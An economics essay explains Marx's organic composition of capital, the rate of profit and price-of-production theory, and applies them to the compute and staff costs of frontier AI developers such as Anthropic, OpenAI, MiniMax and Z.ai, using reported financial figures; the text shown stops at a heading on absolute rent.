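# Marx's organic composition of capital and the concentration of returns in frontier AI

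## What is the organic composition of capital?

The organic composition of capital is a ratio that the German philosopher and economist Karl Marx (1818–1883) used in *Capital*. Roughly, it compares what a business spends on machines, buildings, materials and energy with what it spends on wages. Marx expected the ratio to rise as capitalism developed. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, spend more on compute (the processing power that trains and runs the models) than on anything else, including staff. That looks like an extreme case of what Marx described, and people have begun to ask whether his theory predicts where the profits from AI will end up.

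Marx had several theories that are relevant here, and people often confuse them. He argued that a rising organic composition lowers the average rate of profit across the whole economy. He had a separate theory of how industries with different compositions divide the total profit, and another of how capital gathers into fewer and larger firms. A large compute bill has different implications under each theory.

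### Constant capital, variable capital and surplus value

Marx sorts capital by what happens to its value during production. In *Capital Volume 1*, he describes a spinning mill where the value of the cotton and of the worn part of the spindle reappears in the yarn, unchanged in amount. A machine that cost £150 can never add more than £150 to the value of the things it helps to make, however useful it is. He therefore calls money spent on means of production **constant capital**, or *c*.

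Marx called money spent on wages **variable capital**, or *v*, because workers can add more value than their wages cost. In his example, a worker adds three shillings of value in six hours, enough to cover the day's wage, and then works another six. The employer pays nothing for the value added in those last six hours. Marx called this value **surplus value**, or *s*, and held that all profit comes from it.

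Dividing *s* by *v* gives the **rate of surplus value**, *e* = *s*/*v*, which Marx also treated as the degree of exploitation. For this worker it is 100%. The **rate of profit**, *r* = *s*/(*c* + *v*), sets the same surplus against everything the capitalist laid out, materials and machines included. Now write *k* for *c*/*v* and divide the top and bottom of the profit rate by *v*:

*r* = *s*/(*c* + *v*) = (*s*/*v*) / (*c*/*v* + 1) = *e*/(1 + *k*)

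If *e* stays the same, a higher *k* means a lower *r*. The Marxists Internet Archive's *Capital Vol. III Part I* has Marx's own arithmetic for three capitals that pay the same wages and draw the same surplus from their workers:

| *c* | *v* | *s* | *e* | *k* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 3 | 25% |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 5 | 16⅔% |

Only the outlay on means of production differs from row to row, but *e* can also change. If the workers in the bottom row produced a surplus of 24, *e* would be 120% and the rate of profit would return to 20%. Marx's prediction of a falling general rate of profit holds only if *k* rises faster than *e*, and economists have disputed for more than a century whether it must do so.

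### The technical, value and organic compositions

Marx's "organic composition" is not quite the same as *c*/*v*. He distinguishes three compositions of capital in chapter 25 of the first volume of *Capital*, "The General Law of Capitalist Accumulation."

The **technical composition** is the physical mass of means of production that a given amount of labour sets in motion, such as the cotton and spindles per spinner. The **value composition**, *c*/*v*, is the same relation measured in value. The **organic composition** is the value composition in so far as it "mirrors the changes" of the technical one. A rise in *c*/*v* therefore counts as organic when workers handle more equipment and materials, but not when it comes only from higher material prices.

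For example, an AI developer might employ ten engineers at $100,000 a year and own 400 chips that cost $10,000 each. Ignoring electricity and buildings, which would add to *c*, *c* is $4 million, *v* is $1 million and *k* is 4. If the price of chips then halves, the same 400 chips are worth $2 million and *k* drops to 2, although each engineer still works with 40 chips in the same way. If the company then spends another $2 million on 400 more chips, *k* returns to 4, with 80 chips per engineer.

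| | Chips per engineer | *c*/*v* at current prices | *c*/*v* at the old chip price |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Chip price halves | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| Developer doubles its chips | 80 | 4 | 8 |

The value composition is the same at the end as at the start, even though the physical ratio has doubled.

Price matters for profit too. If the engineers produce $1 million of surplus value throughout, halving the chip price takes the rate of profit from 20% to 33⅓%. Marx has a case with the same proportions in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Capital Vol. III*. Two businesses each pay £100 in wages to 100 workers, who use the same quantity of machinery and raw materials. These cost £200 in one business and £400 in the other, and the profit rates are 33⅓% and 20%. (Marx later listed cheaper means of production among the influences that slow the fall in the rate of profit.)

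One more equation ties the price and the physical quantity together. Let *M* be the quantity of means of production, *p* the price of a unit, *L* the number of workers and *w* the wage. Then

*k* = *pM*/*wL* = (*p*/*w*) × (*M*/*L*)

The last bracket is the technical composition. The bracket before it is the price of equipment and materials relative to wages, which can fall while the technical composition rises. Marx thought this had happened in spinning. He wrote that half the capital in the trade was constant at the start of the eighteenth century, and seven eighths by his own day. By these figures, *k* rose from 1 to 7. Over the same period, the mass of material and equipment that a given amount of spinning labour used up had grown "many hundred times". If that means, say, 350 times, then the price of a unit of means of production must have fallen to about a fiftieth of its earlier level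 relative to wages. Marx still expected *k* to rise over the long run, but much more slowly than the physical mass.

In *Rereading Capital* (1979), the British Marxist economists Fine and Harris propose measuring the organic composition as *c*/*v*, with equipment and workers' consumption goods valued at their "old values", before the rise in productivity has cheapened them. For most purposes, that amounts to *c*/*v* at unchanged prices, the last column of the table above. They insist, however, that the difference between old and new values is more a matter of concept than of date. In their account, the organic composition belongs to production alone, and new values form only when the goods reach the market.

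Saad Filho (1994), in *Value Theory Reconsidered in the Light of Recent Debates*, reads Marx in much the same way, holding that if the technical composition does not change, neither does the organic composition, whatever happens to the value of the inputs. Ben Fine supervised that thesis, so it is hardly independent confirmation. But Marx's discussion of farm rents, in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Capital Vol. III Part VI*, supports this reading. He imagines a capital of 40*c* + 60*v* whose raw materials rise in price from 30 to 80. It becomes 90*c* + 60*v*, or 60*c* + 40*v* in percentages, and now looks just like a more mechanised business. Marx concludes that capitals of equal organic composition may differ in value composition.

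Yet Marx did not always use the term that way. In a passage in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Capital Vol. III Part II*, the organic composition depends on both the technical relation and the price of the means of production, which is hard to reconcile with a measure that holds prices constant. The manuscripts for the third volume were unfinished when Marx died, and he may not have settled on one usage.

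Many later writers have ignored the distinction and used *c*/*v* under the name of organic composition. Saad Filho counts Ronald Meek and Nobuo Okishio among them, two economists whose work shaped the later debate. Others changed the formula as well. For a capital of 80*c* + 20*v* with a surplus of 20, Saad Filho's survey yields the following "organic compositions":

- 4, for those who use *c*/*v*
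- 0.8, for Paul Sweezy, who used *c*/(*c* + *v*)
- 5, for Anwar Shaikh, who used (*c* + *v*)/*v*
- 2, for Shane Mage, who used *c*/(*v* + *s*)
- 0.2, for Howard Sherman, who used *v*/(*c* + *v*), a ratio that falls when the others rise

Empirical work mostly uses *c*/*v* because accounts record money and seldom record how many machines each worker operates. The ratio is a reasonable stand-in for organic composition when prices are steady. The price of computing power is not, so a figure for an AI company should come with the source and year of the prices used.

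### Yearly flow or capital tied up

The size of *c* also depends on whether it is counted as a yearly flow or as a stock. Marx gives the example of a machine worth £1,000 that wears out in 1,000 days. The whole machine is used every day, but only £1 of its value passes into each day's product. A yearly flow includes the year's wear on the machine and the year's materials, while a stock includes the machine's full value, since that is the money its owner has tied up.

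Measuring *c* as a flow or as a stock can give very different results for the same company. The developer described earlier has $4 million of chips, $1 million of wages and $1 million of surplus value. If the chips last four years, *c* as a flow is $1 million a year, so *k* is 1 and the rate of profit is 50%. As a stock, *c* is $4 million, so *k* is 4 and the rate of profit is 20%.

The stock is the better measure for the rate of profit, because Marx defined that rate on the capital *advanced*, meaning everything the owner had to put up, and investors compare businesses on the same basis. The flow is the right measure for calculating how much value a product contains. Fine and Harris set fixed capital aside and count only the means of production that a business uses up in a period, and Saad Filho's value composition includes machines only through their depreciation. Both approaches would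 give much lower figures than a stock measure for any company that owns a lot of hardware.

Wages also turn over. If the developer's sales replace its wage fund every three months, it never has more than $250,000 tied up in wages, though it pays out $1 million over the year. Friedrich Engels, who edited the third volume after Marx's death, wrote in a note that Marx's profit formula holds strictly for a single turnover of the variable capital. For a whole year, he wrote, one should use the annual rate of surplus value, which is *e* multiplied by the number of turnovers, or 400% here. With *v* at $250,000, *k* rises to 16, and *r* = 4/(1 + 16), or about 23.5%.

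So two businesses with different compositions can earn the same return. Engels worked out such a case in a note to the third volume's chapter on differing compositions (also in the Marxists Internet Archive text). A capital of 90*c* + 10*v* that turns over twice a year earns 20% a year, as does a capital of 80*c* + 20*v* that turns over once. In *Capital's Pons Asinorum*, Veronese Passarella (2013) argues that economists have neglected Marx's treatment of turnover. He gives a general definition of the rate of turnover and uses it to reformulate the annual rate of profit.

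Renting chips further complicates measuring *k* for AI. A developer that rents its chips has a yearly bill but no hardware on its books, while the cloud company that owns them has the hardware and probably rather few workers. Only the cloud company will have a high *k* by the stock measure, but both may have one by the flow measure. The rent also includes the cloud company's profit, so the developer's *c* is larger than the wear on the chips alone.

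The yearly flow also depends on how long a chip lasts. If better chips make the old ones obsolete after two years instead of four, an accountant will write them off twice as fast, and the flow doubles from $1 million to $2 million. Marx would not have added the extra loss to the value of the product. He held that when an invention makes a type of machine cheaper to build, existing machines of that type lose value and pass less on to whatever they produce. He called this loss moral depreciation, which is separate from wear and falls on the owner. Because company accounts treat the loss differently, a figure for *c* taken straight from a balance sheet will probably contain some error.

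### The labour theory of value

This all depends on the claim that labour alone creates new value. Without it, there is no particular reason for surplus value to vary with the wage bill. At a rate of surplus value of 100%, a capital of 90*c* + 10*v* produces a surplus of 10, and a capital of 10*c* + 90*v* produces 90. Marx wrote that if the two produced the same surplus, value would have to come from something other than labour, and political economy would have no rational basis.

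Most economists reject the theory. They explain prices by supply and demand, and they treat machinery as contributing to output in its own right. Hirsch (2021), in *Marxism, logic, and the law of the tendency*, calls the theory "empirically and systematically false". His objection is an old one that Marx knew. Competition tends to even out profit rates between industries, but if goods sold in proportion to the labour they contain, industries with a lot of machinery would earn far less than the rest. Saad Filho defends Marx by arguing that his main aim was to show that profit is a form of surplus value, not to calculate prices. That may be right as a reading of Marx, but it does little to help predict what a particular company will earn.

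Even if the objection is right, *r* = *e*/(1 + *k*) still holds as arithmetic for any company that pays wages, with *s* as ordinary profit and *c* and *v* as ordinary costs. Hirsch makes a related point that, given its assumptions, two of which he doubts, the argument for a falling rate of profit works equally well in exchange values, which are close to everyday prices.

Without the labour theory, there is little reason to expect *e* to be similar across companies. If our developer, still with a *k* of 4, makes a profit of three times its wage bill, its rate of profit is 60%. A Marxist would call most of that surplus profit, meaning profit above the general rate, and would trace it to value that workers elsewhere produced. Another economist might attribute it to market power, a few unusually good researchers, or the chips. *k* and *r* are the same under either explanation, so they cannot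 show which is right.

Marx's predictions therefore need two tests when applied to AI. The first assumes, as he did, that all profit comes from labour, and works out what should follow for companies that employ few people and use many chips. The second drops that assumption, treats *c*, *v* and *s* as plain sums of money, and checks whether profits move with *k* as he expected.

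## How do an AI developer's costs divide between compute and labour?

Both tests need values of *c* and *v* for real companies. Outsiders can examine the accounts of four AI developers: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. OpenAI's published figures do not separate out pay. At the other three, compute cost between 2.7 and 3.8 times as much as staff in the latest period with figures for both. That ratio is lower than talk of giant data centres might suggest, and it depends heavily on how one counts the shares that AI companies give their employees.

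No company keeps its accounts in Marx's categories, so each ratio here comes from classifying costs as constant or variable capital, then dividing one published or estimated figure by another. Chips and the electricity they use are clearly constant capital, but other costs are harder to classify, and the choice can double the ratio.

### Rented chips, owned chips and data

Anthropic rents nearly all of its compute. In the first half of 2026 it invested only $482 million in its own equipment and buildings (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026), while its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026).

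A developer's entire cloud bill counts as constant capital (*c*) for the developer. Marx's spinner buys cotton at a price that covers the planter's wage costs and profit, and the whole price counts as *c* for the spinner. Likewise, the cloud company's wages and profit are not part of the developer's own variable capital (*v*) or surplus value (*s*).

*k* is hard to compare between a developer that rents its compute and one that owns it. Suppose a developer pays $100 million in wages and $300 million in rent, so that *k* is 3. Of the rent, $220 million covers wear on chips and buildings, $20 million covers electricity, $10 million covers technicians' wages, and $50 million is the cloud company's profit. If the developer buys the cloud company, its *c* falls to $240 million and its *v* rises to $110 million. *k* falls to about 2.2, even though the chips and workers are the same.

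If the merged company also bought the chipmaker, *k* would probably fall again. Marx rejected Adam Smith's view that one could continue like this until all constant capital had dissolved into wages, profit or rent, because every stage uses up some means of production of its own.

Anthropic is also changing how it gets compute. Tully reports that it has begun to buy the chips for some data centres that other companies operate, and that chips and other gear make up about 80% of a data centre's cost. Buying may not change the yearly expense much, since depreciation on the chips replaces rent. But the capital that Anthropic has tied up will rise sharply, and so will *k* on the stock measure.

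Some arrangements fall between renting and owning. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the research firm Cape Fear Advisors, describes a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle carries about $35 billion of debt, and the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. Legal title is a poor guide here to who advanced the capital, because lenders put up most of the money and Broadcom bears much of the risk.

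Data raises a similar problem. A developer's payment to a publisher for an archive is constant capital. So is its payment to a contractor whose workers write and grade sample answers, though most of that money may end up as wages. If the developer employed the same people itself, their pay would be *v*, so outsourcing raises *k* without changing the work.

Text that a developer copies from the web for free adds nothing to *c*. Marx remarked that science also generally costs the capitalist nothing, but that capitalists still exploit it. The developer may have to pay later, however. In September 2025 a court gave preliminary approval to a settlement of a class action that authors had brought against Anthropic, with publishers among the class members. An accountant records such a payment as a cost, but Marx might have called it a kind of rent, since copyright owners can charge for access to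 something that costs almost nothing to copy.

### Salaries and shares

Marx did not count all salaries as variable capital. He held that clerks and salespeople who only help to buy and sell goods create no surplus value, even though their employer gains from their unpaid hours. On that view, an AI company pays its sales staff, and perhaps its lawyers and lobbyists, out of surplus that other people produced. Anthropic's personnel expense for the first half of 2026, $3.152 billion, covers the whole company. The ratio of compute to variable capital is 2.8 if all of that expense counts as variable capital, and would be 3.8 if a quarter of it went to such staff.

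About $2.2 billion of that $3.152 billion was stock-based pay (shares or rights to shares that the company gives its staff), as Rijo reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026).

Stock pay can be treated as a wage because employees get the shares in return for work, and without them would ask for more cash or leave. It can also be treated as a share of profit because the company lays out no money. Existing owners bear the cost, since each grant reduces their stake in the company, and the shares are only worth something because buyers expect profits. Marx defined variable capital as money that the capitalist advances, so a rate of profit in his sense should probably leave stock pay out. A measure of how much of a company's income its workers receive should include it.

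The size of the pay packages also fits poorly with Marx's view that wages tend towards the cost of keeping and training a worker, with allowance for what people in a given society expect. Dividing $3.152 billion by the 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September gives about $595,000 each for six months' work. The true average was higher, because the company had fewer employees earlier in the year. It seems unlikely that an AI researcher's upkeep costs more than a million dollars a year. Some of this pay, whether in stock or large cash bonuses, looks like a share of surplus profit.

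Share prices also affect the accounts directly. American companies generally value a share grant on the day they make it and spread the expense over the years in which the employee earns it. If the share price rises fivefold, a new grant of the same number of shares is recorded at five times the expense. Measured *v* can therefore rise without any hiring.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's matching of employees' gifts to charity produced $2.0 billion of non-cash expenses in the third quarter. Employees don't receive this money, though the promise of matching may help to recruit them. Marx would most likely have counted the expense as a use of surplus value.

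### The trained model

Developers build a model from compute, data and researchers' time, then use it for months to answer customers. Accountants generally write off the cost of training immediately as research spending, but in Marx's terms the model is closer to a machine that a company has built for its own use. The researchers' wages are variable capital while they are building the model. Once it is in service, those wages are part of the cost of a means of production, so they count as constant capital.

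Suppose a developer spends $80 million on compute and $20 million on wages to train a model in one year. It then sells access for two years, paying $30 million a year for inference (running the model for users) and $5 million a year for support staff.

| | *c* ($m) | *v* ($m) | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training year | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Each year of sales, with training already written off | 30 | 5 | 6 |
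| Each year of sales, with half the model's cost included | 80 | 5 | 16 |

The last row includes the model's $100 million cost, spread over two years, and the inference bill. Strictly, Marx would value the model by the labour that went into it, including the researchers' unpaid hours, which would make *k* even higher.

Real developers train the next model while selling the current one, so their accounts mix the first two rows. The mix depends on how far along the business is. The research group Epoch AI estimates that research and development took 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, 79% of MiniMax's in the first three quarters of that year and 95% of Z.ai's in the first half.

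The ease of copying models complicates this further. For Marx, a commodity's value depends on the labour needed to reproduce it now, not the labour originally spent on it. Copying a model file takes almost no labour. A secret model keeps its value only while competitors would have to repeat the work of developing it, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model for free. If a company builds a service on an open-weight model, the model is a means of production but adds nothing to the company's *c* beyond the compute needed to run it.

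### The published accounts

Anthropic made its own figures public when it filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. The table shows them alongside Epoch AI's figures for 2025 and the OpenAI figures that the press obtained.

| $ million | Revenue | Total costs | Compute | Staff | Other | Compute ÷ staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 1,163 | 3,298 | 2,334 | 538 | 426 | 4.3 |
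| Anthropic, all of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 4,500 | 9,700 | 6,800 | up to 2,900 | – | 2.3 or more |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16,286 | 16,979 | 8,945 | 3,152 | 4,882 | 2.8 |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 53 | 314 | 180 | 48 | 86 | 3.8 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 27 | 312 | 192 | 72 | 48 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13,070 | 33,990 | – | – | – | – |

Total costs for Anthropic's two half-years and for OpenAI are calculated as revenue plus the operating loss. Anthropic's staff cost for early 2025 is calculated from the 486% rise over the following year reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). "Other" in Anthropic's half-years is total costs minus compute and staff costs.

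Epoch AI based its cost estimates for Anthropic on press reports and calls them "somewhat speculative". The news site The Information had reported that the company expected to lose $5.2 billion on $4.5 billion of revenue, which implies costs of $9.7 billion. It also reported $4.1 billion of spending on training and a gross margin of 40%. Epoch AI inferred that the other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, paid for inference. It counted the remaining $2.9 billion as staff costs, though that figure includes every other cost.

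This seems to overstate pay. Anthropic's own filing puts staff costs at $538 million for the first half of 2025, so pay would have had to more than quadruple in the second half to account for all of the $2.9 billion. The true ratio for the year was probably well above 2.3.

The Chinese figures are more reliable, since MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI includes stock-based pay and other non-cash expenses in both companies' costs. Each company spent several times its revenue, so these ratios are for young businesses that did not yet have many customers.

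Anthropic's "other" costs grew from about $0.4 billion to $4.9 billion in a year, and part of the growth probably has little to do with machines or wages. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services and keep a cut. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic books the customer's full payment as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as a sales and marketing cost. In Marx's scheme, that cut is profit a producer gives up to a merchant for selling its goods. Counting all $4.9 billion as *c* would give a ratio of 4.4 for the first half of 2026.

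The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' summary, OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.92 billion, and close to half of its total costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute and also one of its investors. Microsoft received about $17 billion, some of which may not have been for compute, and OpenAI also buys compute from other companies.

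Without a figure for staff pay, the ratio for OpenAI is guesswork. If pay were $6 billion, the payments to Microsoft would be 2.8 times as large, and if it were $10 billion, 1.7 times. The higher figure is plausible, because OpenAI's stock-based pay alone reached $4.4 billion in a single year, apparently 2024, after rising more than fivefold, as Muppidi and Mascarenhas reported in *AI Investors’ Dilution Dilemma; Dueling Open Letters for Maguire*.

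The widely reported net losses are a poor guide to how costs divide between compute and labour. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. The company had raised money by issuing notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a larger liability as its valuation rose. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $60.4 billion, about $40 billion more than its operating loss, for similar reasons. These charges are not spending on equipment or labour. They grow when investors become more optimistic about future profits, so including them would lower the calculated rate of profit as expected profits rose.

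### Is the ratio rising?

Marx expected *k* to rise. Anthropic is the only one of the four with comparable figures for two different years, and its ratio of compute expense to total pay fell from 4.3 in the first half of 2025 to 2.8 in the first half of 2026. Its compute expense grew 3.8-fold over that period, while its total pay grew 5.9-fold.

Splitting pay into shares and everything else gives a different picture.

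| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | 3.8 times |
| Stock-based pay | $0.29bn | $2.2bn | 7.7 times |
| All other pay | $0.25bn | $0.95bn | 3.8 times |
| Compute ÷ all pay | 4.3 | 2.8 | |
| Compute ÷ pay without shares | about 9 | about 9 | |
| Compute as a share of all operating costs | 71% | 53% | |
| The same, leaving out stock-based pay | 77% | 61% | |

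Without the shares, *k* hardly moved. The whole fall comes from stock-based pay, which depends on what investors think the company is worth.

Compute's share of total costs fell whether or not stock pay is included, but this share does not measure organic composition. It fell mainly because "other" costs, which belong in neither *c* nor *v*, grew elevenfold. The drop from 71% to 53% therefore mostly reflects the growth of Anthropic's sales and marketing rather than a fall in organic composition.

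Anthropic attributed the extra pay to hiring, but hiring can explain only part of it. The company's revenue of about $1.4 million per employee in the year to September 2025 implies a staff of roughly 2,000. A year later it had 5,300, about 2.7 times as many. If staff numbers grew by a similar factor between the two half-years, average pay more than doubled, while compute spending per employee rose by about 40%.

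In the equation *k* = (*p*/*w*) × (*M*/*L*), *p* is the price of equipment, *w* is pay per worker and *M*/*L* is the physical equipment per worker. *k* may have fallen because *w* rose so steeply. Each employee probably had more computing power than a year earlier, unless the price of compute rose as much as spending on it. On Marx's definition, the organic composition may therefore have risen while *c*/*v* fell. Fine and Harris's method of valuing both *c* and *v* at old prices would show this, but it would require knowing how much compute Anthropic used.

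Compute's share of operating costs rose from 53% to 56% in the third quarter of 2026, reversing the earlier fall. Anthropic's amended filing, dated November 2, gives compute and infrastructure expense of $18.8 billion for the first nine months, with revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.9 billion for July to September, up from $5.6 billion in the previous quarter.

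Anthropic's stock-based pay for the quarter was $1.07 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). If the ratio of compute to pay had stayed at 2.8, total pay would have been about $3.5 billion, including $2.4 billion of non-stock pay. Anthropic spent less than $1 billion on non-stock pay in the whole of the first half, so *k* almost certainly rose.

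That holds unless the charity matching counts as pay. Adding the $1.96 billion charge to stock-based pay gives $3.03 billion, and ordinary pay at the first half's rate would bring the total to about $3.5 billion, putting the ratio back at 2.8. I do not think the matching belongs in *v*, but the direction of a supposed law of capitalist development should not depend on one debatable item, as it does here.

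## Do firms with a higher organic composition earn more profit?

According to Marx, firms with a higher organic composition don't earn more profit per dollar invested. He argued that competition pushes every industry towards the same rate of profit on total capital, whether owners spend it on chips or wages. A company with ten times the capital should earn about ten times the profit, but a company with more machines per worker should earn no higher a return than others.

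Marx's theory of value seems to imply that firms with a higher organic composition earn a lower rate of profit. If goods sold at their values, the capitals of 90*c* + 10*v* and 10*c* + 90*v* compared earlier would earn profit rates of 10% and 90%. Yet Marx conceded in chapter 8 of *Capital*'s third volume (in the Marxists Internet Archive's text) that industries do not differ like this in reality, and that his theory of value therefore looked "incompatible with the actual process". He had promised a solution in 1867, but it did not appear until Engels published the volume in 1894.

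Marx's critics agreed with him about the facts. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk wrote the best-known early attack on the theory. According to the preface to its 1898 English edition, *Karl Marx and the close of his system*, owners expect profit on their whole capital, and businesses with much labour and little machinery do not earn a higher rate, "rather the contrary".

### Marx's five industries

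Marx's solution, in *Formation of a General Rate of Profit (Average Rate of Profit)*, the ninth chapter of the volume, starts with five industries. Each has a capital of 100 and a rate of surplus value of 100%. In a year they use up different amounts of means of production, because some of their buildings and machines last much longer. The table lists them in order of organic composition.

| Capital | Surplus value | Means of production used up | Cost price | Value | Price of production | Price minus value |
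|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60*c* + 40*v* | 40 | 51 | 91 | 131 | 113 | −18 |
| 70*c* + 30*v* | 30 | 51 | 81 | 111 | 103 | −8 |
| 80*c* + 20*v* | 20 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 92 | +2 |
| 85*c* + 15*v* | 15 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 77 | +7 |
| 95*c* + 5*v* | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 37 | +17 |
| All five | 110 | 202 | 312 | 422 | 422 | 0 |

The cost price is the means of production used up plus wages. Adding surplus value gives the value of the product. If every industry sold at value, the owners in the top row would earn 40% on their capital and those in the bottom row 5%, so the latter would soon move their capital elsewhere.

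Marx therefore pools the surplus value, which is 110 on a total capital of 500 across the five industries, so the **general rate of profit** is 22%. Each industry charges its cost price plus 22, and Marx calls this sum its **price of production**. For the 95*c* + 5*v* industry, the price is 10 + 5 + 22 = 37, nearly twice the value of its product. This industry produces 5 of surplus value and receives 22. The other 17 comes from the two most labour-heavy industries, which together give up 26 to the other three. Marx compares the capitalists to shareholders in one company, who draw dividends according to how many shares they hold.

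In symbols, an industry's profit is *r*(*c* + *v*), where *r* is the general rate, so the split between *c* and *v* makes no difference. It only affects how much surplus value the industry gains or loses. Write *K* for the composition of all the capital in the economy, here 390/110, or about 3.5. Since *r* = *e*/(1 + *K*),

profit received − surplus value produced = *ev*(*k* − *K*)/(1 + *K*)

An industry gains if its *k* is above *K* and loses if it is below. In the bottom row, *k* is 19 and the formula gives 17.

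Profit per worker does rise with composition. The 95*c* + 5*v* industry makes a profit of 22 on a wage bill of 5, or 440%, while the 60*c* + 40*v* industry makes 22 on a wage bill of 40, or 55%. A technology company can therefore have a very high profit per employee and an ordinary return on its capital.

Profit also depends on how much capital is tied up, not how much is used up. For example, a cloud company might have $600 million of chips and buildings that last four years, and running costs of $18 million a year. At a general profit rate of 22% a year, it would charge $300 million a year, made up of $150 million for wear, $18 million for running costs and $132 million of profit. This ignores the small sum tied up in running costs. An AI developer that pays this rent and $100 million in wages would spend $400 million a year. But if its customers' payments replaced that money every three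 months, it would have only $100 million tied up, and its profit at the general rate would be $22 million. The cloud company would earn six times as much because its owners put up six times the capital. As the next section shows, real profits in the AI supply chain need not follow this pattern.

The general rate of profit is an average weighted by capital. In another of Marx's examples, four industries would earn 25%, 40%, 15% and 10% if they sold at value. The general rate is 22½% if their capitals are equal, but only about 13% if their capitals are 200, 300, 1,000 and 4,000, because most of the capital is then in the industry with the least labour relative to its capital. A boom in a capital-heavy industry could therefore lower the rate of profit for companies in every other industry too.

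### How competition evens out returns

The next chapter of the third volume, also in the Marxists Internet Archive, describes how returns even out. Capital leaves industries with low returns, where supply then shrinks, and enters those with high returns, where supply grows. Prices move until the returns are about the same. Marx thought this happened faster where capital could move freely, banks pooled savings, and workers could easily change jobs and towns. He also assumed there were no artificial monopolies. Even then, he regarded the general rate only as a tendency, a "never ascertainable average of ceaseless fluctuations".

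Marx considered the extreme case of a capitalist who employs nobody. He called the assumption exaggerated, but held that such a capitalist would earn the same rate of profit as everyone else, out of the unpaid labour of workers in other businesses. On Marx's theory, a fully automated AI company could make a normal profit only because other companies still had employees.

Marx also thought that some very capital-heavy businesses earned less than average. In *Capital Vol. III Part III*, he writes that railways, which have an unusually high proportion of constant capital, pay their investors only something like interest, and that the general rate of profit would otherwise have fallen further. Data centres are similar in that they need huge sums before they earn anything and rely partly on lenders who expect only interest, such as those behind the vehicle that leases Google's chips to Anthropic.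 But Marx gave no railway accounts to support his claim, and a railway's shareholders may earn more than its lenders.

### What does raise a firm's return

Within one industry, however, a firm with a higher organic composition often earns more than its rivals for a while.

Suppose the usual cost of supplying an AI service is $100 million, all the capital is used up in the year, and the general rate of profit is 22%, so the service sells for $122 million. One developer finds a way to supply it for $80 million. If it charges the old price, it makes $42 million, a return of 52.5%. If it cuts the price to $110 million to win customers, it still makes 37.5%. It earns this surplus profit until its rivals adopt the method, when the price falls towards $97.6 million and everyone earns 22% again.

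New methods usually require more equipment per worker, so the leader will tend to have both the higher *k* and the higher profit, but the profit comes from its lower costs, not its composition. The same part of *Capital* gives an example in which a higher composition brings no extra profit. A new machine halves the labour in an article, cutting wages from 2 shillings to 1, but raises the cost of wear from ½ shilling to 1½. Materials stay at 17½ shillings. *c*/*v*, counting only what goes into the article, rises from 9 to 19, but the article costs 20 shillings to make either way. The owner gains nothing by buying the new machine and will probably keep the old one.

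According to Marx, a firm might have lower costs than its competitors because it operates on a larger scale or because it has better methods, such as "chemical manufacturing secrets". An advantage in scale lasts until rivals invest as much, and an advantage in method lasts until they copy it or find something better. Both reasons apply to frontier AI developers, which compete through the size of their training runs and through techniques they keep secret.

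A lead may last longer than this suggests, because a developer can spend this year's surplus profit on next year's model and have it ready by the time rivals catch up with the old one. In a chapter of *The Culmination of Capital* (Campbell and Reuten, 2013), the philosopher Tony Smith discusses surplus profits from innovation, asking in the chapter's title whether they are a missing level of the third volume of *Capital*. Marx wrote that once expensive new equipment becomes standard, smaller capitals can no longer enter the industry. This might protect the leaders from newcomers, but the large firms can still undercut one another.

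In chapter 38 (Marxists Internet Archive text), Marx uses a waterfall as an example of an advantage that rivals cannot copy. Most factories in a country run on steam and spend £100 to make goods that sell for £115. A few use water power, spend £90 and sell at the same price, so they make £25 instead of £15. No investor can build another waterfall, so competition does not remove the extra £10. The waterfall's owner can demand that £10 as **differential rent**, because a manufacturer who pays it still earns as much as everyone else. With interest at 5%, the right to collect this rent would sell for £200, but that right would be worth nothing if the steam factories cut their costs to £90.

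The closest equivalent to a waterfall in AI is probably a site with cheap, plentiful electricity. Chips differ because factories can make more of them, so a high price during a shortage should not last once they do. But if only one company knows how to make a chip that everyone wants, its owners may be able to charge a **monopoly price**, which for Marx depends only on how much buyers want the product and can pay for it. His example is a vineyard that can produce only small quantities of exceptional wine (chapter 46, in the Marxists Internet Archive).

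Marx argues in *Capital Vol. III Part VII* that a monopoly price adds nothing to total surplus value. It moves profit from other producers to the monopolist, and may also lower real wages if workers have to buy the product. Suppose the 95*c* + 5*v* industry in the table can keep competitors out and raises its price from 37 to 67. It makes a profit of 52 on its capital of 100. That leaves 58 of the surplus value for the other four industries, whose return falls from 22% to 14.5%.

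### Absolute rent

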